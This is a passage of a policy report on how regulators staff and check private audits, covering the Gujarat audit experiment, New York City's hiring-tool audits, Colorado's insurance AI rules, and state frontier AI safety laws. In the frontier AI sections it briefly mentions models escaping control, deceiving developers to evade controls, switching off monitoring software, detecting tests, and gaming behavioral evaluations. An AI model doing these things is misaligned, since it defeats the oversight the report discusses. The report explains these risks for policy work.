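- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well they matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

At the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system.

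| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to the repeat visits | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system seem to have favored figures in this range because such figures passed without looking suspiciously good. The new system reduced this practice but didn't end it.

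Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. So the main problem was their incentives, not a lack of skill. This suggests that certifying auditors will not be enough.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extremely high readings count for less. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

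The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. They also warn that the results might fade after two years if auditors started colluding with the people who checked them.

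### What if there is no true reading?

In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney and compare its result with the auditor's. Only some parts of an algorithm audit have a right answer to compare against.

An impact ratio is simple arithmetic, so anyone with the same data should get the same number. A checker can also establish whether the data includes everyone who applied, but only with the employer's records. But two honest auditors could disagree about which months to include, which jobs to combine, and what to do about applicants who didn't state their race. The problem is worse in insurance, where auditors have to estimate race and decide which risk factors to control for. The District of Columbia's study found a smaller gap between Black and white drivers after controls than before, and neither figure is wrong.

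A regulator can settle some of these choices by rule. If New York required twelve months of data and a separate ratio for each type of job, a second auditor could repeat the work and expect to get the same results. Those ratios still might not measure the bias that matters most, but they would be much harder to manipulate.

Where no rule settles the question, a regulator could ask several auditors and see whether they agree. Brundage and colleagues suggest using agreement between auditors as one measure of quality. But auditors who use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula from survey statistics to show how much this matters. If *n* auditors' mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the group is worth only this many independent ones:

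n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five auditors are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent auditors, and however many there are, they are never equivalent to more than two. This limit is especially relevant if auditors start relying on AI tools built on the same underlying model as the system they are checking.

Factories in Gujarat also polluted less, but that result is less likely to carry over to New York City's audits of hiring software. The factories cut pollution because accurate reports could get them closed. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so the city's Commission on Human Rights or a private lawyer would have to act on an audit that showed a low one.

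### The case for private auditors

Private auditors have skills that governments often lack. Brundage and colleagues argue that private bodies can pay more than governments, which may lack the expertise and agility to do the work alone. Several of these researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so their employers could gain from private auditing, but the point about pay is hard to dispute.

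Private auditors can also start quickly. New York employers were posting audits within months of the law's enforcement date, while the District's study took more than two years and Colorado's testing rule is still unfinished.

The law may have wider benefits too. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that it got clients thinking about responsible AI, and one said that clients ended up with a single document describing their system. The profession is also getting organized. In December 2025, eight organizations that evaluate AI set up the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the results.

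The argument that regulators need outside auditors for their technical skill is weaker for hiring audits than for more complicated systems. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to automate Local Law 144's requirements, but they still list data reliability as a problem. If a program can do the calculations, the harder part is getting trustworthy data, and a city with subpoena power is better placed to do that than an auditor who depends on a vendor's goodwill. The argument is much stronger for a model that writes code or handles claims, because deciding what to test takes expertise.

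### Comparing the remedies

Most proposals keep private auditors and add some form of supervision.

| Remedy | What it could stop | What it would miss | Work for the regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accreditation | Unqualified or in-house auditors | Skilled auditors who flatter clients | Moderate, or little if another body runs it |
| Standards for the method | Random test data, hand-picked periods | Incomplete or false data | Heavy at first, then regular updates |
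| Filing audits with the regulator | Lost reports, unnoticed copies | Anything in reports that nobody reads | Light |
| Re-checking a sample | Careless or dishonest work | Errors that both auditors make | Steady, and needs some analysts |

None of the four would find an employer that never has an audit.

Accreditation has attracted the most interest from legislators. According to CIO Dive, in September 2026 California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, and Senate Bill 813, which covers how outside organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. MLex (2026) contrasts this with Illinois, which in July became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to DLA Piper, a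 draft federal bill would have the government license the auditors of large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

California's auditor registry might not help job applicants much. An early draft of the law defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires, and the state's hiring regulations make testing optional. If the final law kept that definition, most hiring audits would not be covered. A city agency could still choose to accept only registered auditors.

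Standards would help New York more, because a second auditor could check the first one's work against them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practicing auditors, turns the city's law into explicit criteria that an auditor can test one by one. But standards are hard to keep current. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards encourage box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a favorable opinion. Partly for this reason, a New York State Senate bill on verifying AI developers would require a state office to review its rules every year.

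The cheapest remedy is to have audit reports filed with the regulator, and Groves and colleagues recommend that regulators run a central repository. Researchers spent hundreds of hours finding 44 New York reports that an agency could have collected with an online form. With the reports in one place, a clerk could check for suspicious results, such as impact ratios above 1 or identical figures from two employers. But in Gujarat, auditors filed every report with the regulator, which barely read them because it assumed they were unreliable.

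Re-checks address that problem directly, and a small agency could afford them. At Gujarat's 20% rate, New York would repeat about nine of the audits behind its 44 reports. An auditor with nine reports would have an 87% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8⁹), compared with 20% for an auditor with only one report. The agency would need the applicants' records, which the published summaries don't include. It could ask the city's technology office or a university to do the work.

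Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to supervise auditors of frontier AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise financial auditors. The nonprofit could inspect audits, have a second auditor repeat some of them with the same access, and revoke an auditor's credentials. To keep any one government from controlling it, they suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members.

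Few proposals take the choice of auditor away from the company, as Gujarat did. Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay for audits, including insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. In the meantime, they suggest limiting the share of an auditor's yearly fees that comes from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%, which auditors may find hard to meet in an industry with so few large developers.

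## How many people do these agencies have, and with what skills?

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had 409 employees in May 2026, and Colorado's Division of Insurance has about 120 positions. Nearly all of these people work on laws other than the ones on algorithms. Neither Colorado nor the city funded new staff when it passed its algorithm law in 2021. Thin staffing, the usual explanation for the weak results, accounts for some of them, but the way legislators wrote the laws probably accounts for more.

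### The headcounts

| Agency | Date | Posts | New posts funded for its 2021 algorithm law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCWP | March 2025 | 399 filled of 475 authorized | None |
| DCWP | March 2026 | 425 filled of 484 authorized | None announced |
| DCWP | May 2026 | 409 filled of 561 authorized | None announced |
| Colorado Division of Insurance | 2025–26 | About 120 in all | None |

Levine told the city council in May 2026 that the DCWP's 561 authorized posts were a record. But the whole increase since March came from 77 posts the mayor had just put in the budget, and the number of people at work fell by 16 over the same two months. More than a quarter of the posts were empty. The plan adds 76 more posts the next year and 28 the year after, for a total of 181 new posts by 2029.

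The number of people at work also overstates how many the agency has for its own work. In March Levine told the council that only 387 of the 425 were doing the DCWP's work. They license more than 45,000 businesses, and in the previous year they carried out over 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations. A complaint takes six months to become an investigation, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani’s Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch*. So even a job applicant who worked out that software had rejected them and reached the right agency would wait until long after the job was filled.

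The agency's budget hasn't grown with its number of positions. The mayor's preliminary budget gave it $74.7 million for the fiscal year starting that summer, and the later executive budget raised this to $78.5 million, still below the $81.7 million that Streetsblog NYC reported for the previous year.

Staffing at state insurance departments has been fairly stable. In 2021, 22 departments added staff and 19 cut staff, according to Germond's *National Association of Insurance Commissioners Releases Volume I*, a summary of the NAIC's yearly survey. Staffing barely changed the next year either, though departments expected their budgets to rise 9.1% in 2023 (PropertyCasualty360's *State insurance departments with the biggest budgets in 2023* (2023)). So in the years when Colorado wrote its first rule and the NAIC wrote its bulletin, departments took on AI with roughly the staff they already had.

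There were 5,978 US insurers in 2021, or about 107 for each of the NAIC's 56 members. A department usually oversees more than that, because it also regulates companies based elsewhere that sell in its state.

Larger insurance departments haven't necessarily made more progress than smaller ones. California's is among the largest and has taken part in the NAIC's pilot, but in November 2026 it was still asking insurers how they use AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The District of Columbia, which oversees one car insurance market and hired a consultant, had published price gaps by race two years earlier.

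### What lawmakers thought the work would take

Colorado's nonpartisan legislative staff estimate what a bill will cost in a document called a fiscal note. The notes for the 2021 insurance law contain remarkably little.

The bill's first version would have required insurers to file disclosures about their outside data from January 2022, and the Division of Insurance would have reviewed them. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's April *Fiscal Note* (2021) estimated no extra cost, because the Division could do the work with its existing money. By September the law required much more of the Division, which now had to write rules for one type of insurance after another, establish a way for companies to test for discrimination, and provide for insurers to use data sources and models that the Division had assessed as fair. In the final note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff again said, in the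 same words, that existing money would cover the work. Neither note estimates hours or mentions a statistician.

| Law | Expected work for the agency | New posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado's insurance law (2021) | Meetings, rules and complaints, with contractors doing examinations | 0 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) | Rules and enforcement, with no estimate in the law itself | 0 |
| Colorado's general AI law (2024) | A "minimal" increase in complaints | 0 |
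| Colorado's replacement AI law (2026) | Writing rules | 0.4 of a lawyer for one year |
| New York City's two laws on "deactivating" delivery workers and drivers | 34 and 170 employees, by the DCWP's own estimate | 77 in the first year, for major new laws in general |

The estimate of zero for Colorado's 2024 law rests partly on an assumption that soon proved wrong. Colorado Legislative Council Staff explained two years later that legislative analysts had assumed the law would not apply to any of the state's existing computer systems, most of which follow rules that people wrote. Then ordinary office products gained generative AI features, and the state's technology office had to catalog them and evaluate their risks. That was a cost to the state as a user of AI, and nobody revised the estimate of what enforcement would take.

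Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate for the replacement law because of time constraints, and the analysts halved the figure two days later. The Division of Insurance got nothing, although it may have to update its own rules on what insurers disclose.

In New York, Local Law 144 (New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*) provides no posts or money, and the DCWP's commissioner later testified that the agency had received no new resources for it. For comparison, the last row of the table covers two other laws involving the same agency, which limit when apps can cut off delivery workers and ride-share drivers. Levine told the council how many staff those laws needed, and its majority leader replied that the agency had to get those posts. The 181 posts now planned are still fewer than the 204 that the two laws were supposed to need, so none seem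 likely to go to work on hiring software.

### Which skills are short?

The agencies are already good at some of the kinds of work needed to check an algorithm. Their investigators and lawyers can find out whether a company uses a tool, demand its records and read its internal messages. Those skills were enough for much of the Earnest case in Massachusetts. Recomputing an impact ratio takes someone comfortable with a spreadsheet.

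Insurance is harder, because someone has to match premiums to claims and judge which risk factors are legitimate. Insurance departments employ actuaries who do this kind of work when they review rates, but estimating race from names is a newer specialty. The scarcest skill is probably testing a complicated model directly, for example by altering one fact in a claim file to see whether the fraud score changes. A civil rights agency or the DCWP has had little reason to hire someone who can do that.

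Low pay makes it harder to hire technical staff. New York budgeted $17.9 million for 181 new posts, or about $99,000 each. Colorado's funding for 0.4 of a full-time lawyer is equivalent to about $115,000 for a full year. The New York average includes inspectors and office staff, so a data scientist might get more. But experienced actuaries and data scientists can usually earn more than that average from the insurers and software companies they would be checking, so agencies may soon lose the people they train well.

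Funded posts also take time to fill. The DCWP had 59 vacancies in March 2026, before it received the new posts.

### Borrowing the skills

The NAIC has its own specialists, who help state actuaries review the predictive models in insurers' rate filings. Sharing specialists makes sense because a state that sees only a few unusual models a year can't keep an expert busy. The state still makes the decision. The specialists help only with models that insurers have to file, which mostly set prices. Insurers don't normally file fraud models, such as the imaginary Prairie Mutual's, with anyone.

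Training is more limited. When the NAIC's AI working group met in March 2026, it had an hour for its minutes, an update on the examination pilot, a talk by Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC's staff on applying the model bulletin, and a panel on governance (NAIC). Andrews had also given the 2024 talk on estimating race, so the training seems to depend heavily on one person. The panelists were a lawyer from Faegre Drinker, which advises insurers, and an executive of Monitaur, which sells AI governance software. Regulators were therefore learning about good governance from people whose clients they regulate, though these may well have been the best people to ask. The pilot has probably taught examiners more, because the twelve states met nearly every week to discuss companies' actual answers.

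According to both fiscal notes for Colorado's insurance law, outside firms perform market conduct examinations and insurers pay them directly, so the Division's headcount doesn't cap the number of examinations. The regulator normally chooses the examiner even though the company pays, which avoids the worst feature of New York's system.

Contractors can't decide what counts as a failure. Without a testing rule, an examiner in Colorado could check whether an insurer keeps the inventory it attested to, but would have no official way to measure bias. No examination under the regulation is publicly known, so there is no record of how well contractors would do. The closest evidence is from the District of Columbia, where ORCAA produced an analysis that the department probably could not have done alone.

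New York's technology office helped the DCWP write its rules, but the DCWP's reviewers didn't consult the office about suspicious audits. Agencies can easily overlook outside experts when no one is responsible for consulting them.

**Universities and volunteers.** Students spent at most about 195 hours searching for New York's audits (391 employers at up to 30 minutes each), or five weeks of one person's time, and produced the first public picture of how the law was working. The American Academy of Actuaries gave Colorado pages of free technical criticism. But researchers leave when the paper is done, and the fullest collection of New York's audits stops in November 2024. Volunteers also choose their own subjects, and a professional body's members mostly work for the industry being regulated.

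Language models could do much of the agencies' reading. A model could go through every report that Colorado's insurers file, mark which duties got a specific answer and which got boilerplate, and list what changed since last year. Staff could check a sample of the results and call the insurers with the least specific answers. In New York, a model could pull the numbers out of all 44 published reports and flag the impact ratios above 1 in an afternoon.

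AI could also help with the statistics. Asking a good model to criticize Colorado's 2023 draft test would very likely have revealed that the test set no minimum size for a change in a coefficient.

Colorado treats the reports as trade secrets, so to use AI on them the Division would need a system that keeps them confidential. A model would also be no better than a person at verifying an insurer's account of itself just by reading it. None of these agencies is publicly known to have used AI to check an insurer's or employer's algorithm, so its value to them is still unknown.

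### Was it the staffing or the law?

Lorelei Salas, who ran the DCWP from 2016 to 2021, told Streetsblog NYC that protections on the books "mean nothing if there is no one out there to enforce them." The best evidence that staffing matters is that the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the 32 New York companies where the DCWP's staff had found one problem. Better reviewers, or the same ones with more time and using the agency's own workbook, would have caught more.

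The rival explanation is that the laws gave agencies little to enforce, and critics of New York's law made this argument before enforcement began. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) opposed an early draft because it would "give cover to vendors to continue to sell discriminatory systems". In April 2021, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project complained in its *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020* that the draft required an audit only before a tool was sold, didn't require an outside auditor, let companies keep selling and using biased tools, and set penalties too low. The council fixed the first two problems but left biased tools legal and fines low.

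The difficulty with relying on complaints was also publicly known when the council passed the bill. O'Brien (2021) began an Associated Press report at the time, *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, by noting that candidates rarely know when such a tool has rejected them.

Comparing two laws that the DCWP enforces also supports this explanation. The agency recovered $47.5 million for New Yorkers in 2025, including $38.9 million from a single settlement with Starbucks over workers' schedules. That settlement must have taken careful work with a large company's records. The agency was just as short of people to enforce the scheduling law, but that law let it calculate what Starbucks owed and to whom. Local Law 144 has no equivalent provision. The comparison is imperfect because the agency also had years of experience with wages and schedules and none with bias.

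Massachusetts also suggests that legal design matters. Its attorney general credited four people with the Earnest case, and they used an old statute that bans unfair practices outright.

| Weak result | Would more or better staff fix it? | Would a better law fix it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCWP reviewers missed flaws in published audits | Yes | Partly, by requiring a standard format |
| Employers decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover them | Partly, by demanding records from a sample | Yes, with a broader definition |
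| Hardly anyone complains | Partly, by looking without complaints | Partly, with notices that name the tool |
| Employers can keep using a tool with a bad result | No | Yes |
| Colorado has no testing rule after five years | Partly, with a statistician to draft it | Partly, with a deadline and a clearer standard |
| Colorado has published nothing from insurers' reports | Partly, with someone to compile them | Yes, by requiring a yearly summary |

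Colorado's case is harder to judge. The Division was trying to decide which differences in risk can justify a gap between groups, and the District of Columbia's study shows that hiring a consultant doesn't settle that question. But the 2023 draft had mistakes that gave the industry good reasons to object, and an experienced statistician on staff would probably have caught them.

By a rough calculation, one person could do the basic work in New York in about a year. Repeating the students' search would take five weeks. Asking a random sample of 50 large employers what software they use, and following up, might take three days per employer, or 30 weeks. Re-checking nine published audits at two weeks each would take another 18 weeks. The agency has 152 empty posts. An employer fined $1,500 a day for 66 days would owe the city as much as one of its new employees earns in a year.

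The two explanations are also connected. A law that doesn't prohibit any outcome brings in little money and wins few grateful voters. A commissioner with 1,230 investigations to run therefore has good reason to assign the next hire to other work, and legislators who expect companies to comply see no need to pay for enforcement.

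## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and with what staff?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers. In California and Illinois the companies report to the state's emergency management agency, and in New York they will report to a new office inside the department that regulates banks and insurers. None of the laws lets state staff test a model or specifies how many people will read the reports. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028. The US federal government, the UK and the EU have bodies that evaluate models, but only the EU's can require access.

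### Which companies the laws cover

The three laws share nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Most of the duties fall on these companies.

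The laws cover catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws do not cover biased hiring or insurance decisions.

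The computing threshold has the same weakness as New York City's hiring law, because each company works out for itself whether the law applies. The threshold may also go out of date. As training methods improve, a company could build one of the best models in the world with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the laws would not count it as a frontier model. California's legislators expected something like this and required the California Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, according to the department's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In doing so, the department must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies are covered.

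### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework. The developer must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must follow the framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

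The law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company that sets a very high threshold for "dangerous" and sticks to it complies, while one that sets a strict standard and misses it once can owe a penalty. This gives companies a legal reason to promise less.

The company must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers must summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted original for five years.

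Frontier AI developers send two kinds of confidential report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

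This law defines an incident narrowly. It doesn't require a company to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt. It also doesn't require a report when a model breaks into a hospital's computers, as long as the model injures nobody, does limited damage and doesn't deceive its developer to get around its controls. A regulator would probably want to hear about both.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. An employee who works on these risks can sue if the company retaliates against them for warning the authorities, and the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. These employees may be the state's best source of information, because the law gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer, demand its records or test a model. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under older statutes but first needs a reason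 to suspect wrongdoing.

Unlike Colorado's insurance law, California's frontier AI law requires yearly reports to legislators. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must report anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' warnings.

### New York's office and who pays for it

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. They did, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

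The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's duties but tightens some terms. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A large developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries less often than every three months. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation, and again only the attorney general can sue for them.

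The larger difference is the office itself, which will be part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS) and report to its superintendent. It can write regulations and add reporting requirements, such as requiring companies to submit their frameworks. Cal OES has no comparable power under SB 53.

Every large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must name the developer's main owners and three contact people, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest qualifying company's revenue.

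Large developers also pay the office's costs in proportional shares, much as banks and insurers pay for DFS. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, earlier versions of the bill had no such charge, and California's law has none. If the office employed 20 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, and eight companies split the $5 million equally, each would pay $625,000, or 0.125% of $500 million in revenue. The act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares, but the companies could afford a much bigger team under any likely method.

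### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third frontier AI law on July 6, 2026 (Levi and colleagues). Its whistleblower rules and disclosure requirements take effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit requirements take effect a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Legislators in the other two states, California and New York, had considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. The first version of New York's bill also called for outside auditors. Instead of audits, both final laws require companies to disclose what use they make of outside assessors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI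 regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Receives reports | Cal OES | New office in DFS | Emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
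| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers pay for oversight | No | Yes | Yes |
| First yearly report to legislators | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. This is mostly a governance review. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above 60. The auditor would check that the company ran the test and, if a model scored 65, held it back. The law doesn't require the auditor to consider whether the test was any good or 60 was a sensible limit, though a thorough auditor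 might raise it.

The independence rules are slightly better than New York City's for hiring audits. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier AI safety, and its report must disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest. But the developer still picks the auditor and can rehire or replace it each year, and nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's work. The experiment in Gujarat, where factories stopped choosing their own auditors, suggests that this is a serious omission.

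The auditor may also see more than the state does. The company must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can redact the copy it sends the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the company can redact that too. Still, the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have thought that the state might get one. By comparison, the Massachusetts attorney general can demand raw data on the state's borrowers under the settlement with Earnest.

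The company may also forbid the auditor to copy documents, take notes or work off-site. There is good reason for these limits, since a leaked safety file could help an attacker, but they would make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

*HB4705*, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, also provides for audits of large frontier developers. It would require companies to report incidents to the attorney general and would cover chatbots and child protection.

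### Who will read the reports?

It is unclear how many people any of the three state offices has assigned to this work.

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed 1,914 positions and $3 billion for Cal OES, with most of the money passing through as grants and disaster aid, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The agency's cybersecurity center runs the online portal for SB 53 reports. Its page linking to the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, tells companies what to submit but not who will review it. The Senate agenda also lists items on implementing new legislation for both Cal OES and the attorney general's department, which has about 6,100 positions. These items were not scheduled for discussion, and some of their funding may be for SB 53.

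In August 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom assigned the same center a new program that will use AI to find software vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to attacks (California Governor's Office, 2026). If the program brings in people who understand advanced models, they could help with the SB 53 reports. Without enough new staff, the center's employees will have to split their time between the program and the reports.

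Cal OES has had trouble overseeing technical contractors before. It expected to finish a new 911 call system by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. By early 2026 it had spent $456.6 million, and the system is now due in 2030. Senate staff wrote that the agency's earlier updates had left out or understated significant challenges. The 911 project belongs to a different division from the cybersecurity center, so it is only weak evidence of how the center will do.

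New York's act gives its office no fixed size, budget or head, and Davis Polk described the office as "as-yet-unnamed". Illinois's agency will charge large developers for its costs and, under the text the state Senate passed, can also recover any shortfall from earlier years (Illinois General Assembly). In September 2026, Governor Pritzker set up an AI Cabinet of experts and agency representatives. According to *Illinois Governor Creates Cabinet to Explore AI Regulation* (Szalinski, 2026), the cabinet will analyze AI incidents and recommend policies through 2027. Its members are unpaid advisers.

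The number of reports should be small. If eight large developers each sent a quarterly summary, an office would receive 32 a year, which one person could easily read. Judging them is much harder. Suppose a company reports that it tested whether a model could switch off its monitoring software and found the risk to be low. A reader would need to know how many attempts the model had, whether it could tell it was being tested, and how much computing power the testers let it use. The amount of computing power alone can change the result, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests.

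### The bodies that can test a model

The strongest public testing teams belong to national governments and the EU. The staffing and budget figures below are from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed a lot since.

| Body | Money and staff | What it can demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, for its predecessor | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (2025) | Nothing |
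| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025), for all its work on AI | Documents, information and access to models |

The US center, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. Companies sign agreements that let the center's staff test their models, sometimes before release. The UK institute, part of a government department, works the same way with a much larger budget. A developer can refuse either one, or offer only a few days of access or a version of the model with its safeguards on.

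Voluntary access has worked fairly well so far, since the leading American developers have let both bodies test models. But testers who need a developer's permission have some reason to avoid offending it, much like an auditor of hiring algorithms who wants to keep a client. They also can't compel access if a company stops cooperating, and that company may be the one they most need to test.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, which acts through the AI Office, much stronger powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can require documents and information. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the model and its source code. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since August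 2026. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of the American states', so it should cover more models.

The AI Office's 125 staff also handled research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act, and only some of them worked on the safety of advanced models. The EU therefore probably has fewer testers than Britain, although it has a legal right to test and Britain does not.

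State laws could make the voluntary system work a little better. Large developers must publish how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, so the public should be able to notice if a developer stops inviting them. California and New York may also pass incident reports to the federal government, so a state office that couldn't make sense of a report could ask the US center for help, though the center would have no duty to provide it.

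### Can Washington override the states?

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 can't cancel a state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that. The order called for a task force to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the state rules it considered a problem, and threatened to restrict broadband grants and other funding to states with AI laws. The White House promised to spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to Levy, but laws on catastrophic risk don't obviously fit any of those categories.

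By June 2026 no lawsuits or funding cuts were known to have followed. The White House had published a national policy framework that urged Congress to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's views. A bipartisan House draft in June drew heavy criticism from leading members of both parties. State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and Illinois passed its law during this period. In October, Szalinski still described the federal approach as hands-off.

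The argument for overriding state laws, that a company shouldn't have to satisfy 50 sets of rules for one model, is fair in general but weak against these three because they are so alike. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate nationwide. California and Illinois have barred their cities from regulating frontier developers, so cities there can't pass a law on those developers like New York City's law on hiring tools.

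If the federal government sets incident-reporting rules at least as strict as the states' own, all three states can let companies follow those instead. Illinois will accept federal rules only if they also require independent audits.

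## Which lessons about staffing carry over to frontier AI?

Most of the staffing lessons from the hiring and insurance laws carry over to frontier AI, but two need changing. First, states can tell fairly easily which companies are large developers, so the danger is that a company will exempt individual models or incidents rather than itself. Second, rechecking a random sample of records works well for a hiring tool but would almost certainly miss the rare events that the frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

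### How frontier AI differs from hiring and insurance

| | Hiring and insurance | Frontier AI | Effect on staffing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Thousands of employers and insurers | Five or six leading developers | A small team can look at all of them |
| Measure | The impact ratio, which is flawed but easy to repeat | None that experts agree on | Reviewers need judgment as well as arithmetic |
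| Rival employers | Insurers and software firms | The developers, which pay far more than a state | Recruiting is harder |
| Harm | Moderate gaps across many decisions | Rare and possibly catastrophic | Small samples find almost nothing |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets and personal data | The same, plus details that could help attackers or competitors | Reviewers need secure systems |

The hardest of these problems is probably that nobody has a measure comparable to the impact ratio for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about this risk are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. A model may score well on tests of its behavior only because training taught it to game them.

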